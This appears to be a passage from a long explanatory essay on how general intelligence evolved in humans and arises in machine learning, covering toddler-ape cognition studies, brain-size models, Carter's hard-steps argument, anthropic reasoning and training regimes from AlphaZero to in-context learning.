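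### Testing toddlers and apes

If humans simply have more general intelligence than other apes, young children should do better than apes on every kind of problem. If humans are instead specialised for learning from each other, children should do better on social problems first, then use their social skills to learn to solve other kinds. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested these predictions on 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children had been talking for about a year but had not started school.

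The physical tasks, such as tracking a hidden reward or choosing a tool that would work, involved space, quantities and causes. Children and chimpanzees were both right about 68% of the time, and orangutans about 59%. In the social tasks, participants had to follow someone's gaze, understand a hint about where food was, or copy the solution to a simple but not obvious problem. Children were right about 74% of the time, compared with 33–36% for the apes.

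The results on individual tasks suggest that the children were better at particular skills, rather than slightly better at everything. Chimpanzees did better than children at following rewards that changed places, combining quantities, and using a stick to pull in a reward. Children did better at tracking a reward that moved out of sight and at three tasks that required them to judge causes before acting. They also beat both ape species on five of the six social tasks.

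One objection is that the apes had to learn from and communicate with another species, and a chimpanzee might learn more from watching another chimpanzee. All of the apes had grown up in close contact with people, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

The physical tasks also compared toddlers with chimpanzees that were mostly much older, ten years on average. Adult humans are far better than chimpanzees at reasoning about physical problems, and we can't tell from the study whether they improve because of culture or because of a general capacity that is still developing in toddlers. But a child of two and a half already has a brain more than twice the size of an adult chimpanzee's. If a larger brain automatically made an animal better at everything, the children should have shown some advantage on the physical tasks by that age.

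*The Structure of Individual Differences in the Cognitive Abilities*, a later analysis, supports the idea that young children's social skills are distinctive. It reports that the nonspatial tasks formed a single factor in chimpanzees but split into separate physical and social factors in children.

### What made the human brain grow

Human brains have tripled in size over about four million years. McElreath (2018) points out in *Sizing up human brain evolution* that humans, unlike other apes, put brain growth ahead of body growth. This keeps children small, vulnerable and unproductive for longer, so the brain must have brought a large benefit later in life.

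*Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution* (González-Forero and Gardner, 2018) uses a mathematical model to work out what that benefit might have been. In the model, a female divides her energy between growing her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. Her brain uses some of its energy to learn and remember skills, which she uses to get more energy. She faces four kinds of challenge: getting food alone, getting food with a partner, competing against another individual, and competing alongside a partner against another pair.

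The researchers tried every mixture of these challenges to see which led to the brain and body sizes of modern women. The best match had 60% solitary challenges, 30% cooperation, 10% competition between groups and almost no competition between individuals.

These percentages describe how often females face each kind of challenge, not how much each kind contributed to brain growth. In the best-fitting model, cooperation made brains smaller, because a female could rely on her partner's skills instead of spending energy on growing her own. The increase in brain size came from ecological challenges, which she had to solve alone.

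Competition between individuals did not produce human-sized brains and bodies in the model either. It led to smaller brains or to large brains in bodies that were too small, depending on how quickly the benefits of skill levelled off. When competition was common, rivals could become so skilled that energy was very hard to get, and it was then better to stop investing in growth and breed early. Arms races in this model could therefore collapse, unlike the dune hens' contest over hidden beetles, and none settled at a human brain size.

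For human-sized brains to evolve, the benefits of learning also had to level off slowly. If a young ape gains 10 units of food from its first year of learning, 3 from its second and 1 from its third, it soon has little reason to keep learning. If it gains 10, 8 and then 6, a large brain and a long childhood are more worthwhile. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture could cause this slower decline, because a child who has mastered one skill can go on to learn many others that earlier people invented. But this is an interpretation of the result that the model didn't test, because it doesn't include culture.

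The finding that cooperation shrinks brains is compatible with the cultural intelligence hypothesis, because the two concern different kinds of help. A partner who cracks nuts for you makes your own brain tissue less useful, while one who teaches you to crack them makes it more useful. The model includes only the kind of cooperation in which individuals of the same age do tasks for each other. The finding is therefore evidence against some social explanations of human brain size, but not against social learning.

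The close match to human brain and body size is less impressive than it sounds, because the search could adjust three independent shares to match two numbers, adult brain mass and adult body mass. The model also reproduced the timing of human childhood and adolescence, but the researchers had adjusted several other values by hand until growth roughly fitted the data. The failure of so many mixtures, especially those with a lot of competition between individuals, is more informative.

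### Brain growth as a by-product

The 2018 model found only the end point of evolution. González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, revised it to follow the path there. (Hominins are humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees.) In the model, under the conditions that led to modern humans, brain mass grew from about 0.6 kg to 1.3 kg. Selection acted directly only on the number of ovarian follicles ready to release eggs, which determines fertility in the model, and never directly favored larger brains.

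On one account, the human brain grew large as a by-product of selection for fertility. A mutation that put more energy into brain growth led to more skill, which brought in more energy, some of which supported additional ovarian follicles in adulthood. This genetic link between brain size and later fertility arose because ecological challenges were difficult and the benefits of learning declined slowly.

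This conclusion follows largely from how the model is set up. It gives every female the same chance of survival at each age and makes fertility depend only on follicles, so nothing else can be under direct selection. A larger brain still helps a female have more young by helping her get the energy for them, and this is usually what biologists mean when they say that selection favoured large brains. The model is more useful for showing how this benefit depends on the way an animal grows and learns.

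González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025), in *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, compared the revised model with fossils. The model's path to modern humans was fairly realistic if each step lasts about 11,500 years, a figure they assumed for illustration. But the brains of *Homo heidelbergensis* and Neanderthals reached their final size too early, and those of two earlier species grew and shrank in ways the researchers consider unrealistic. The model also suggests that earlier hominins got most of their food through cooperation and later ones increasingly worked alone, but there is little evidence for or against this.

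Fossils offer some support for a feedback process. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, found that brains grew mainly within species rather than in jumps from one species to the next, and that they grew faster in more recent lineages. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* also found that a model with accelerating growth fitted relative brain size better than one with a steady trend.

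We would expect accelerating growth if larger brains and accumulating knowledge drove each other, but rivalry could produce it too. *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?* names these as the two main explanations that could produce runaway growth. In González-Forero and Gardner's model, arms races don't produce human-sized brains, which is some evidence for culture over rivalry. It isn't strong evidence, because the model includes only rivalry over energy and not, for example, over mates.

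### The gap between humans and chimpanzees

Researchers explain the gap between humans and chimpanzees in several ways. Humans may have more of the same general capacity, since a brain three times larger could hold more in mind and learn faster. They may also have new social abilities, such as teaching, language and a better understanding of what others intend. Or the gap may consist mostly of accumulated culture that chimpanzees don't acquire. These explanations overlap, because language helps people copy one another and accumulating knowledge requires a brain that can store it.

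Recent history is strong evidence that culture accounts for much of the gap. Over the past 10,000 years, people have invented writing, cities and computers, while the average human brain has, if anything, become slightly smaller. A larger brain therefore can't explain why an engineer can do so much more than a Stone Age forager. Brain size is also only weakly linked to g among living people. Burkart and colleagues suggest that this is because human skills depend so heavily on what others teach.

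Growing up among people is not enough for a chimpanzee to learn what humans learn. The apes in Herrmann's study had close contact with humans and still did badly on the social tasks. Researchers have taught some apes to use many symbols, but those apes have not come close to a child's use of language. So humans must have inherited something that lets them take in culture.

The toddler tests suggest that this inheritance includes special social abilities, as Herrmann and colleagues argue. They expect that a child who grew up outside any human culture would develop few distinctively human skills, though nobody can ethically test this. In Muthukrishna's simulations, copying slightly more accurately can determine whether knowledge accumulates or disappears, which is one reason social abilities could matter so much.

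Language also makes knowledge more valuable. Pinker (2010), in *The Cognitive Niche*, observes that people can trade know-how for help and still use it themselves. A hunter who tells a neighbour where the deer are still knows it himself, but he loses any meat he gives away. Intelligence, language and cooperation could therefore have evolved together, each making the others more useful.

The evidence is weakest on how much of the difference between humans and other animals comes from a larger general capacity. The equal scores on physical tasks are evidence against a large human advantage at age two and a half, but one could appear later. Comparing adults doesn't settle this, because every human adult has had years of help from a culture. Burkart and colleagues note that even among humans, it is notoriously difficult to design an intelligence test that is fair across cultures.

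The direct evidence therefore supports special social abilities and accumulated culture more strongly than a larger general capacity. Still, general capacity probably grew at least somewhat, because the human brain tripled in size even though it uses so much energy, and people can learn astronomy and chess in addition to social skills.

### Doing mathematics without having evolved for it

Humans can learn calculus, but this ability didn't help our ancestors have more children. Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Charles Darwin, thought that abstract intelligence would have been useless to early humans and that natural selection therefore couldn't explain it. Pinker replies that early humans needed to reason because they relied on knowledge and cooperation to survive. He adds that people can use metaphor to apply abilities that evolved for physical and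 social problems to abstract subjects. For example, we talk about numbers as if they were places on a line, where 9 is further along than 5 and subtraction means moving back.

Humans share some of these older abilities with other apes. In the tests by Herrmann and colleagues, chimpanzees, orangutans and toddlers were about equally good at judging which of two amounts was larger. Speakers of Mundurukú, an Amazonian language with no exact words for numbers much above five, can compare and roughly add large sets of dots, but they have trouble with exact subtraction once the numbers are larger than about four or five. Exact arithmetic therefore seems to depend not only on a sense of quantity but also on number words or other symbols, which people have to invent and pass on.

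Written symbols also let people solve problems too large for working memory. Most people can't multiply 47 by 36 in their heads. On paper, they multiply 47 by 6 to get 282, multiply 47 by 30 to get 1,410, and add the results to get 1,692. At each step they need to remember only a few digits and some facts they learned at school. The method works because of place value, in which the 3 in 36 means thirty. Very few of the people who use the method could have invented it.

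With practice, such steps become a secondary module, which frees working memory for a harder problem. A mathematician's ease with equations is therefore not evidence of an evolved module for algebra.

Advanced mathematics appears only where people have notation, teachers and years to study, which also counts against an inherited module for mathematics. Selection could have favoured working memory, a sense of space and the ability to learn from others because they helped people find food and deal with each other. People could then use these abilities for calculus once earlier generations had developed the mathematics it depends on.

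## Whether evolution was likely to reach general intelligence

Evolution may never produce general intelligence in an animal, even if it would be useful and the animal has enough food to support it. Selection works through small changes, so it can stop at a narrow solution even when a better general one exists. At least one lineage, our own, evolved enough general intelligence to develop calculus, but it is hard to tell how likely that was.

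### How selection gets stuck

Biologists often picture the possible designs for an animal as a landscape in which similar designs lie close together and fitter ones lie higher. Selection moves a population uphill. At the top of a low hill, called a local optimum, every small change lowers fitness, so the population stays there even if a much higher hill is nearby.

The dune hen needed both a better memory and more self-control, and either one alone left her with fewer young. A population can still gain both parts by luck, but the wait depends heavily on how many parts are missing. Suppose there are 100,000 hens, a generation lasts a year, and each part arises by mutation in one hen in a million. A hen with one of the two parts then appears about every five years. Her line shrinks by 5% a generation, so it totals about 20 hens before it dies out, and about four hens with one part are alive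 at any time. One of their chicks will gain the other part about once in 250,000 years.

If the mechanism needs three parts, and hens with two of them do 10% worse than their neighbours, the same reasoning gives a wait of about 8 billion years, which is longer than Earth is likely to be habitable. Whether evolution produces a design can therefore depend more on the intermediate steps than on how good the final design is.

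Neural networks can get stuck in a similar way. A network contains many adjustable numbers, and its loss measures how badly it does on its training tasks. Training repeatedly changes the numbers a little in whatever direction lowers the loss. The loss landscape is like an upside-down fitness landscape, with good designs in the valleys. Training can settle in a shallow valley, where the network has only narrow skills. The parallel is inexact because training calculates which small changes will help, whereas selection depends on random mutations.

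### Easy paths and hard paths

In 2020 the AI researcher Richard Ngo separated two questions about such landscapes: how much better general designs score than narrow ones, and how easy the general designs are to reach. The easy-paths hypothesis is that in many task environments, general designs do far better and small improvements lead to them. The hard-paths hypothesis is that such environments are rare. It could be true even if general intelligence were the best design almost everywhere, because small improvements might rarely lead to it.

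Ngo was mainly interested in training machines, but supported the hard-paths hypothesis with a thought experiment about animals. Ngo imagined another species with as many neurons as humans have, but with no increase in its brain's weight or energy use. Only its brain would evolve, not its body, and it would live away from humans. Ngo asked whether, after about a hundred million years, the species would be able to do advanced mathematics or work out scientific laws.

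If easy evolutionary paths to general intelligence are common, many species should reach it. Ngo expected most to gain only additional narrow skills that suit their way of life. Many animals are too solitary to benefit much from communicating, and no social species besides humans has anything like human language. Other animals can't handle complex tools. A species might also become so good at exploiting other animals that further intelligence would benefit it little.

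The thought experiment removes the energy demand that rules out many species in the life-history account, which leaves the question of whether evolution would find a path to general intelligence. But its result is only a guess, because nobody has observed a species evolve without that demand.

Elephants are the nearest real case of an animal that seems well placed to develop science but has not. They live long, social lives, can manipulate objects with their trunks, and have brains much larger than ours. Ngo pointed out that their not having developed science is, alone, little evidence that a large brain and a social life are not enough, because if elephants had developed it first, they could have made the same argument about primates. A stronger argument would have to show that elephants would not have developed science even with much more time, and that depends on understanding which abilities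 their way of life rewards.

Ngo also listed features of human ancestors that may have led them to evolve general intelligence: large groups, the extra energy in cooked meat, coordinated hunting, sexual selection, a long childhood, teaching, the need to notice when others broke social rules, nimble fingers, vocal ability and sharp senses. If all ten were necessary, and each had an independent 50% chance of being present, the chance of having them all would be less than 0.1%. If any seven were enough, the chance of having at least seven would be 17%. It would be higher if the features tend to occur together, as large groups and coordinated hunting probably do.

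*The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) describes a disagreement between the biologist Ernst Mayr and the astronomer Carl Sagan over how likely human-like intelligence was to evolve. Mayr thought it improbable because only one of about 50 billion species had evolved it. Sagan replied that an outcome can be likely if many paths lead to it, even if each path is very unlikely. A long list of features that helped humans can't settle the disagreement, because it describes only one path.

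### Why our own existence is weak evidence

The fact that evolution produced us is weak evidence that general intelligence was easy to reach, because of an observation selection effect. Anyone who asks how likely intelligence was to evolve must live in a world where it did, even if such worlds are rare.

Suppose 100 billion planets have life. If one in ten of them produces observers, there are 10 billion planets with observers. If only one in a billion does, there are 100. An astronomer who picked a planet with life at random and found observers on it would have strong evidence for the first possibility, because that finding is 100 million times more likely under it (0.1 divided by 0.000000001). But we didn't pick Earth at random. Under either possibility, all observers find that life on their own planet produced observers.

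Most other traits don't have this problem. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, use echolocation as an example. Suppose that either 1% or 100% of planets with observers also have animals that echolocate. Humans could exist without bats, so finding bats on Earth multiplies the odds of the second possibility relative to the first by 100.

This reasoning relies on the self-sampling assumption, the rule that you should reason as if you were a random member of some class of observers. Under a rival rule, the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence for theories that predict more observers like you. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a coin toss. God creates ten people in numbered rooms if the coin lands heads, and a thousand if it lands tails. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms.

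Under the self-sampling assumption, heads is now 100 times as likely as tails, because everyone would be in those rooms after heads but only 1% of people would be there after tails. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence had already made tails 100 times as likely as heads, so the two effects cancel and the odds are even.

For the planets, the self-sampling assumption leaves the odds between easy and hard paths where they started. The self-indication assumption favours easy paths by 100 million to one, since 10 billion planets with observers is 100 million times as many as 100. It therefore restores the naive argument almost in full. (It does not favour the easiest path imaginable, because observers who evolved very quickly would find themselves on younger planets than ours.)

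The self-indication assumption lets us conclude a lot from the mere fact that we exist. If we gave any chance beforehand to the idea that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us, the assumption makes that idea certain. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues add that it could support any bizarre theory with a large enough population. These consequences are a good reason not to rest the case for easy paths to intelligence on this assumption, but philosophers have not settled whether it or the self-sampling assumption is right. The evidence from Earth's history matters most to someone who reasons by self-sampling.

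### What repeated evolution can show

Selection effects guarantee only that our own ancestors acquired everything they needed. If the step from a simple worm-like animal to a flexible learner had only a one-in-a-million chance of happening on a planet like ours, we would still find it in our own ancestry, but we should not expect to find it again in crows and octopuses. Shulman and Bostrom therefore treat convergent evolution, in which separate lineages evolve similar traits, as evidence that this step was not extremely hard.

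There are two main objections to this conclusion. Crow and octopus brains may work in ways that natural selection can't easily extend to human-level reasoning, just as a chess program can beat any human at chess but isn't a useful starting point for anything else. Separate lineages may also have relied on the same improbable trait, inherited from a common ancestor. Eyes, for example, evolved many times, but they all use light-sensitive proteins that an early common ancestor already had.

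Kulveit and Hadshar (2023) generalize the second point in *Lessons from Convergent Evolution for AI Alignment*. Sharks and dolphins evolved similar bodies because both hunt fish at speed, but both were already vertebrates, and invertebrates in the same water did not evolve that shape. Convergence always starts from something the lineages share. Apes, crows and octopuses all started with neurons. If neurons that could support large, flexible brains were a rare accident, we could not infer how rare from the fact that intelligence later evolved in all three lineages.

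### Carter's hard steps

The timing of evolution offers another kind of evidence. Humans appeared about 4.5 billion years after Earth formed, and the brightening Sun will probably make the planet uninhabitable in roughly another billion. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued that this is a strange coincidence, because evolution and the ageing of a star seem to have nothing to do with each other. (Carter used the Sun's full lifetime of 10 billion years. The shorter modern estimates make the match closer.)

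If observers usually evolved much faster than they did on Earth, we would expect to find ourselves on a younger Earth. Carter thought it implausible that the average time matched the lifetime of a star by coincidence. The remaining possibility was that observers usually take far longer to evolve than their planets last. In that case, almost no planets produce observers, and the few that do tend to produce them late in the planet's life.

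Carter attributed the delay to a few hard steps, each of which would take longer on average than the planet's whole habitable period. The chance of completing one hard step is roughly proportional to the time available, so the chance of completing n of them in sequence grows roughly as the nth power of time. Of the planets that complete four hard steps within their habitable period, only about 6% (0.5⁴) will have done so by its midpoint.

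The steps also tend to be evenly spaced. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* (Watson, 2025) puts step m out of n, on average, at m/(n + 1) of the way through the habitable period. Four steps would fall at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. Humans appeared at about 80%, so four steps fit best. Carter first proposed one or two steps, which were the genetic code and a final breakthrough in brain development, and later updated the count in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007).

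The timing of the steps can limit how many of them were hard, but it can't show how hard each one was. Shulman and Bostrom quote an example from the economist Robin Hanson. A person has one hour to pick five locks, which would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. Among people who succeed, the three hardest locks each take about 15 to 20 minutes on average, and so would a lock that normally took a million years.

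If there were seven hard steps, about 21% of successful planets would complete them as early as Earth did (0.8⁷). With twenty, the figure is about 1%, and with a hundred it is practically zero. So luck can't have accelerated our evolution at hundreds of separate points. Hard steps are also unlikely to cluster. If there were seven and the last was the origin of humans, the chance that another fell within the 6 million years since our split from chimpanzees is less than 1%.

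The limit would not apply if nervous systems evolved quickly on every planet, but most early designs couldn't grow into large, flexible brains and whichever design came first filled the available niches. Most planets would then never evolve such brains, while the few lucky ones would show no delay. In *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* (2022), Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall make the related suggestion that a critical step may appear to happen fast because it had to happen before a quicker alternative led to a dead end. The early appearance of a step in the fossil record therefore doesn't prove that the step was easy.

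Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried to quantify Carter's argument. They started by giving equal weight to every order of magnitude, up to 10 billion billion years, for the average time each step takes. In a version with three steps (the origin of life, complex cells and intelligence), these assumptions gave a 27% chance that a planet like Earth had better than a 1% chance of success. Adding the actual dates of the steps lowered that 27% to about 0.2%.

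The dates rule out very fast steps, but they fit extremely slow steps as well as they fit moderately slow ones. The weight given to extremely slow steps therefore depends on the upper limit the researchers chose for how slow a step could be. The result is strong evidence that intelligence was not quick and certain to evolve, but much weaker evidence that the odds of it evolving were one in a trillion.

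### A planet that was not ready

Carter wrote that it was hard to think of a reason why humans should have been greatly delayed. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, reply that Earth scientists can easily think of one, the lack of oxygen. People can't live permanently where there is less than about 53–59% of today's oxygen, and the atmosphere has stayed above that level only for about the last 400 million years. Humans could not have survived during the first 91% of Earth's history, even if they had evolved sooner.

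The hard-steps model also relies on each proposed step having apparently happened only once. Mills and colleagues offer two explanations that don't require the step to be improbable. The first lineage to succeed may have blocked later ones by taking the niche or changing the environment. Or the step may have happened several times, with all but one of the lineages dying out and leaving no trace.

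The amoeba *Paulinella* illustrates the second explanation. Biologists long thought that complex cells had only once turned a captured bacterium into a permanent internal structure for photosynthesis, the event that led to plants. Then they found that *Paulinella* had done something very similar about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of it are known. If a similarly small group had died out a billion years ago, nobody would suspect that it had existed.

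Oxygen explains why humans didn't appear earlier, but it doesn't remove Carter's coincidence. Oxygen took several billion years to build up in the atmosphere, and it is not obvious why that should be close to how long the Sun keeps Earth habitable. Mills and colleagues suggest that oxygen may build up at different rates on different planets, and nobody knows whether Earth is typical. They claim to have found a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not to have refuted it.

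Watson combines the two ideas by adding delays after a hard step, during which the next one can't happen because the planet is still changing. If these delays total 1.5 billion years, the best-fitting number of hard steps falls from four to two or three. Watson still counts the origin of humans as a hard step, since a technological species could in principle have evolved at any time in the past 500 million years.

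Telescopes may be able to test part of this. If there are no hard steps, many old, Earth-like planets should have oxygen in their atmospheres, whereas Watson predicts that we will almost certainly find none with oxygen produced by photosynthesis. But the test covers only the early steps, because an oxygen-rich planet could have many animals without any of them having evolved human-level intelligence.

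### The last step

Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, gives three possible explanations for the repeated evolution of clever animals. It may be fairly easy for evolution to get all the way from simple nervous systems to human intelligence. It may be easy to reach the intelligence of crows and octopuses, but hard to get further. Or these animals' common ancestor may have had a brain that was unusually easy to extend. We can't tell which is right from convergent evolution alone, because no separate lineage has evolved human-level intelligence.

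The absence of a second human-level species is not strong evidence for a hard last step. The first species to reach that level can take over the niche and drive its competitors extinct, so it will usually be alone. Mills and colleagues mention the Neanderthals, whom modern humans may have driven out. Even if Neanderthals were our equals, they came from an ancestor that already had a large brain and made tools. They would show that the last step was easy for descendants of that ancestor, but not that it would be easy for crows or octopuses.

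The timing is weak evidence of how difficult the last step was. Suppose the step became possible 400 million years ago, when oxygen was high enough, and will remain possible for a billion years from now. Suppose also that, without a time limit, it would take 100 million years on average. Then only about 2% of the planets where it happens in time would wait at least as long as Earth did. That share would be about 41% if the average were 500 million years, and about 71% if it were a trillion. So the last step was probably not very easy, but the dates can't distinguish a moderately difficult step from a nearly impossible one. If it became possible only once apes or crows existed, the wait was much shorter and the dates are even weaker evidence.

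A more specific reason to expect a hard last step is that language needs both speakers who use symbols and listeners who can interpret them, and neither ability is useful without the other. Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, compare this with the origin of the genetic code, which was useless without the molecules that read it but also specifies those molecules. They conjecture that only a narrow range of evolutionary paths leads through either bottleneck, and that populations outside that range settle into a stable state and stop advancing.

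This claim about the shape of the landscape is a conjecture. Muthukrishna's simulations give it some indirect support, because cumulative culture had a similar threshold in them. But that threshold was lower for animals that already learned from each other, and language may likewise have begun with gestures or calls that were useful before they became symbols.

The lack of language in other clever lineages is better evidence that human-like intelligence is hard to evolve than their lack of cities. Humans might prevent a rival species from building cities, but they couldn't have stopped crows or dolphins from evolving language millions of years before humans existed. The step from flexible cognition to language is therefore probably unlikely for any one lineage over a short period.

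General intelligence could be unlikely to evolve in any one lineage but still likely to evolve somewhere on a planet. If 20 clever lineages each had a 1% chance of reaching it every 10 million years, the chance that at least one would do so within 100 million years would be 87%. If each chance were one in a million, it would be 0.02%. Crows and octopuses make the first case more plausible than it would be if apes were the only clever animals, because they show that a planet can have many clever lineages. They don't show how likely each lineage is to reach general intelligence.

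## Which training tasks have produced general abilities in machines

AI researchers can train similar neural networks on different tasks and compare the results, whereas nobody can rerun evolution with different problems. Some kinds of training have produced superhuman skill that helps with almost nothing outside the training tasks, while others have produced modest skill at a very wide range of tasks.

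### One game at a time

In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, and training makes it more likely to repeat those that led to a reward. In 2018 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published results for AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. Its only reward was 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. In 1,000 games against Stockfish, one of the best chess programs, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest.

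AlphaZero used the same learning method for all three games, but each game needed its own network, trained from scratch, so skill at one game didn't carry over to another. Its successor, MuZero, also learned 57 Atari video games and didn't need the rules in advance, but it still used a separate network for each game.

The skill can be narrow even within a game. In 2017 Ken Kansky and colleagues tested a program that had learned Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle. The program did far worse when they moved the paddle slightly higher on the screen. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues later trained a program to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program. The new program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, mostly by building a ring-shaped position that KataGo misjudged. A strong amateur learned the strategy and beat a KataGo-based program in 14 of 15 games.

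DeepMind's Gato (2022), a single network, learned 604 tasks by imitating expert players and robot controllers, and reached at least half the expert score on more than 450 of them. It had trained on all of these tasks, so Gato is closer to a large collection of modules than to a system that can handle new problems.

### Rewarding variety and rivalry

In 2016 Christopher Stanton and Jeff Clune introduced curiosity search, a method that rewards an agent for doing many different things within its lifetime. They used it to evolve simulated agents in a maze that offered several skills to learn. An older method, novelty search, rewards an agent for behaving differently from other agents. This tends to produce specialists, because agents that had all learned every skill would behave alike and receive little reward.

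Curiosity search produced agents that explored the whole maze, while ordinary novelty search produced specialists. When the researchers changed novelty search to also encourage variety within an agent's lifetime, it did almost as well. However, the agents were generalists only by the standards of a simple maze. *Deep Curiosity Search* (2018) applied the idea to harder problems and found that exploring within a lifetime can improve performance there too.

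OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment (2019) trained two teams against each other. Hiders earned 1 point for each moment when no seeker could see any of them and lost 1 otherwise, and seekers earned the reverse. Neither team earned points for using objects. Over hundreds of millions of games, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, the seekers learned to climb in with ramps, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps away first. The seekers then learned to ride on top of a box, which the designers hadn't known they could do.

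This is the kind of arms race Humphrey had in mind for apes, and it produced increasingly complicated tactics. But most of what the agents learned from competing was specific to hide-and-seek. The team trained them further on five new tasks in the same simulated world, such as counting objects and building to a plan. They learned three of the tasks somewhat better than agents without the hide-and-seek training, but had no clear advantage on the other two.

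### Games made by a program

If training on one game teaches one skill, an obvious remedy is to train on many games. In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) argued that programs should generate the training environments. He noted that learned systems had repeatedly replaced hand-designed ones, for example in computer vision, and that evolution had shown that a simple process could produce general intelligence. He acknowledged that evolution had needed an enormous amount of computation, and he considered generating good environments the hardest part of the plan.

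Experiments soon showed that agents could need a lot of variety in training. In 2019 Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI built 16 simple video games, each with a program that could generate unlimited levels. Agents that trained on a few hundred levels did well on those and much worse on new ones. In some games, the gap closed only when agents trained on about 10,000 levels.

DeepMind's XLand (2021) varied the rules as well as the levels. Each game took place in a simulated landscape and rewarded players while some statement was true, such as "the purple sphere is near the yellow pyramid". The final agents trained on 3.4 million tasks, drawn from about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds. They scored above zero on every generated test task that a human could do, and they could also play hide-and-seek and capture the flag, which DeepMind had kept out of the training. Scoring above zero is a low standard,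 but with about 30 minutes of further training, the agents learned some hard new games that untrained agents could not learn in that time.

A successor called AdA (2023) could solve new XLand problems within a few attempts, about as fast as human players, without further changes to its network. It had learned to experiment and remember what happened, which is much closer to general intelligence than anything AlphaZero learned. But every problem involved moving objects around in the same sort of landscape.

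Later systems learned from people playing commercial video games. DeepMind's SIMA (2024) followed written instructions in several of them. On average, a version trained on all the games but one did nearly as well on the missing game as a version trained on that game alone. By 2025, training on text was producing the broadest abilities. That year DeepMind built SIMA 2 around its language model, Gemini, and this roughly doubled the success rate.

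### Predicting text

When a language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), its loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. If p is 0.5 the loss is 0.69, and if p is 0.9 it is 0.11. This is in one sense a single task, but text covers so many subjects that lowering the loss can require grammar in one sentence and chemistry or arithmetic in the next.

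*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) explains how the same task can also teach a model about actions. Suppose a hen in a story has a hard seed case. She drops it on a rock, and it splits. Predicting what she does teaches the model to choose an action, and predicting the split teaches it what the action leads to. If the story gives the result before the action, the model learns to infer causes from effects.

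OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) was trained only to predict text, but it could translate, answer questions and unscramble words after seeing a few examples in its prompt. This is called in-context learning because the model learns the task from its input, without any change to its network. GPT-3 got about 80% of three-digit additions right. OpenAI searched the training text for 2,000 of these sums and found only 17, so memorised answers can't explain the score.

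But GPT-3's accuracy at addition fell to about 25% with four-digit numbers and 9% with five-digit ones. A child who can add three-digit numbers on paper can add longer ones by the same steps. GPT-3 had learned something more general than a list of sums but less general than the method taught in schools.

Extra training on many kinds of task made such models more flexible. In 2021 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google trained a language model to follow instructions on more than 60 datasets, then tested it on types of task left out of that training. It did better than GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model was given examples of the task. The benefit increased with the number of task types in the training, but only in large models. In models with up to 8 billion parameters, the extra training worsened performance on new types of task, perhaps because the training tasks used up the models'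 capacity.

### When a network stops memorising its tasks

Nobody can count the tasks in a large body of text, so it is hard to say how varied training has to be before a model can learn new ones. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, made the question precise by using an artificial problem. It works like a shop with eight goods and a hidden price list. The network sees what various customers bought and what they paid, and has to predict the next bill. A new price list is a new task. (The real experiment used abstract numbers, which could be negative, and added some random noise to each bill.)

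Two strategies work well. A memorising network compares the bills with every price list from its training and averages those lists, giving more weight to the ones that fit best. A network with the general method works out the prices directly from the bills using ridge regression, a standard technique.

Suppose there is only one good, priced at either 1 or 2 in the training lists. In a new shop, ten customers each buy one and pay 1.4 on average. With the main experiment's noise variance of 0.25, the memoriser puts 98% of its weight on the price of 1 and predicts a bill of 1.02. Ridge regression divides the total paid by the number of purchases plus the noise variance, 14/10.25, and predicts 1.37. With more bills averaging 1.4, the memoriser would put even more weight on the wrong price.

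Raventós and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on different numbers of price lists. With up to about 64 lists, the networks behaved like the memoriser and did badly on new lists. With more, they gradually came closer to the general method. Extra practice on the same lists gave the best evidence of a threshold, somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 lists. It made the networks more like the memoriser below that threshold and more like the general method above it.

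Above the threshold, training produced a method that did slightly worse on the training tasks but worked on new ones. This is surprising because a model that memorised the training tasks would have the lowest possible loss on them.

The threshold was roughly 16,000 lists for 8 goods, 33,000 for 16 and 66,000 for 32, so doubling the number of goods only doubled the threshold. The number of possible lists grows far faster. Even if each price could only be high or low, there would be 256 lists for 8 goods and more than 4 billion for 32. A network can therefore learn a method that works for all the possible tasks without training on most of them.

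A smaller network had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 lists, presumably because it had less room to memorise. A penalty on large values inside the network also lowered the threshold but made the predictions less accurate.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, found the same two strategies, memorising and a general method, in three different problems. They explained the switch between them as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. Memorising gives a lower training loss but becomes more complex with each added task, while the general method stays the same size. This trade-off has much the same form as the break-even model for modules and general mechanisms, with complexity taking the place of food.

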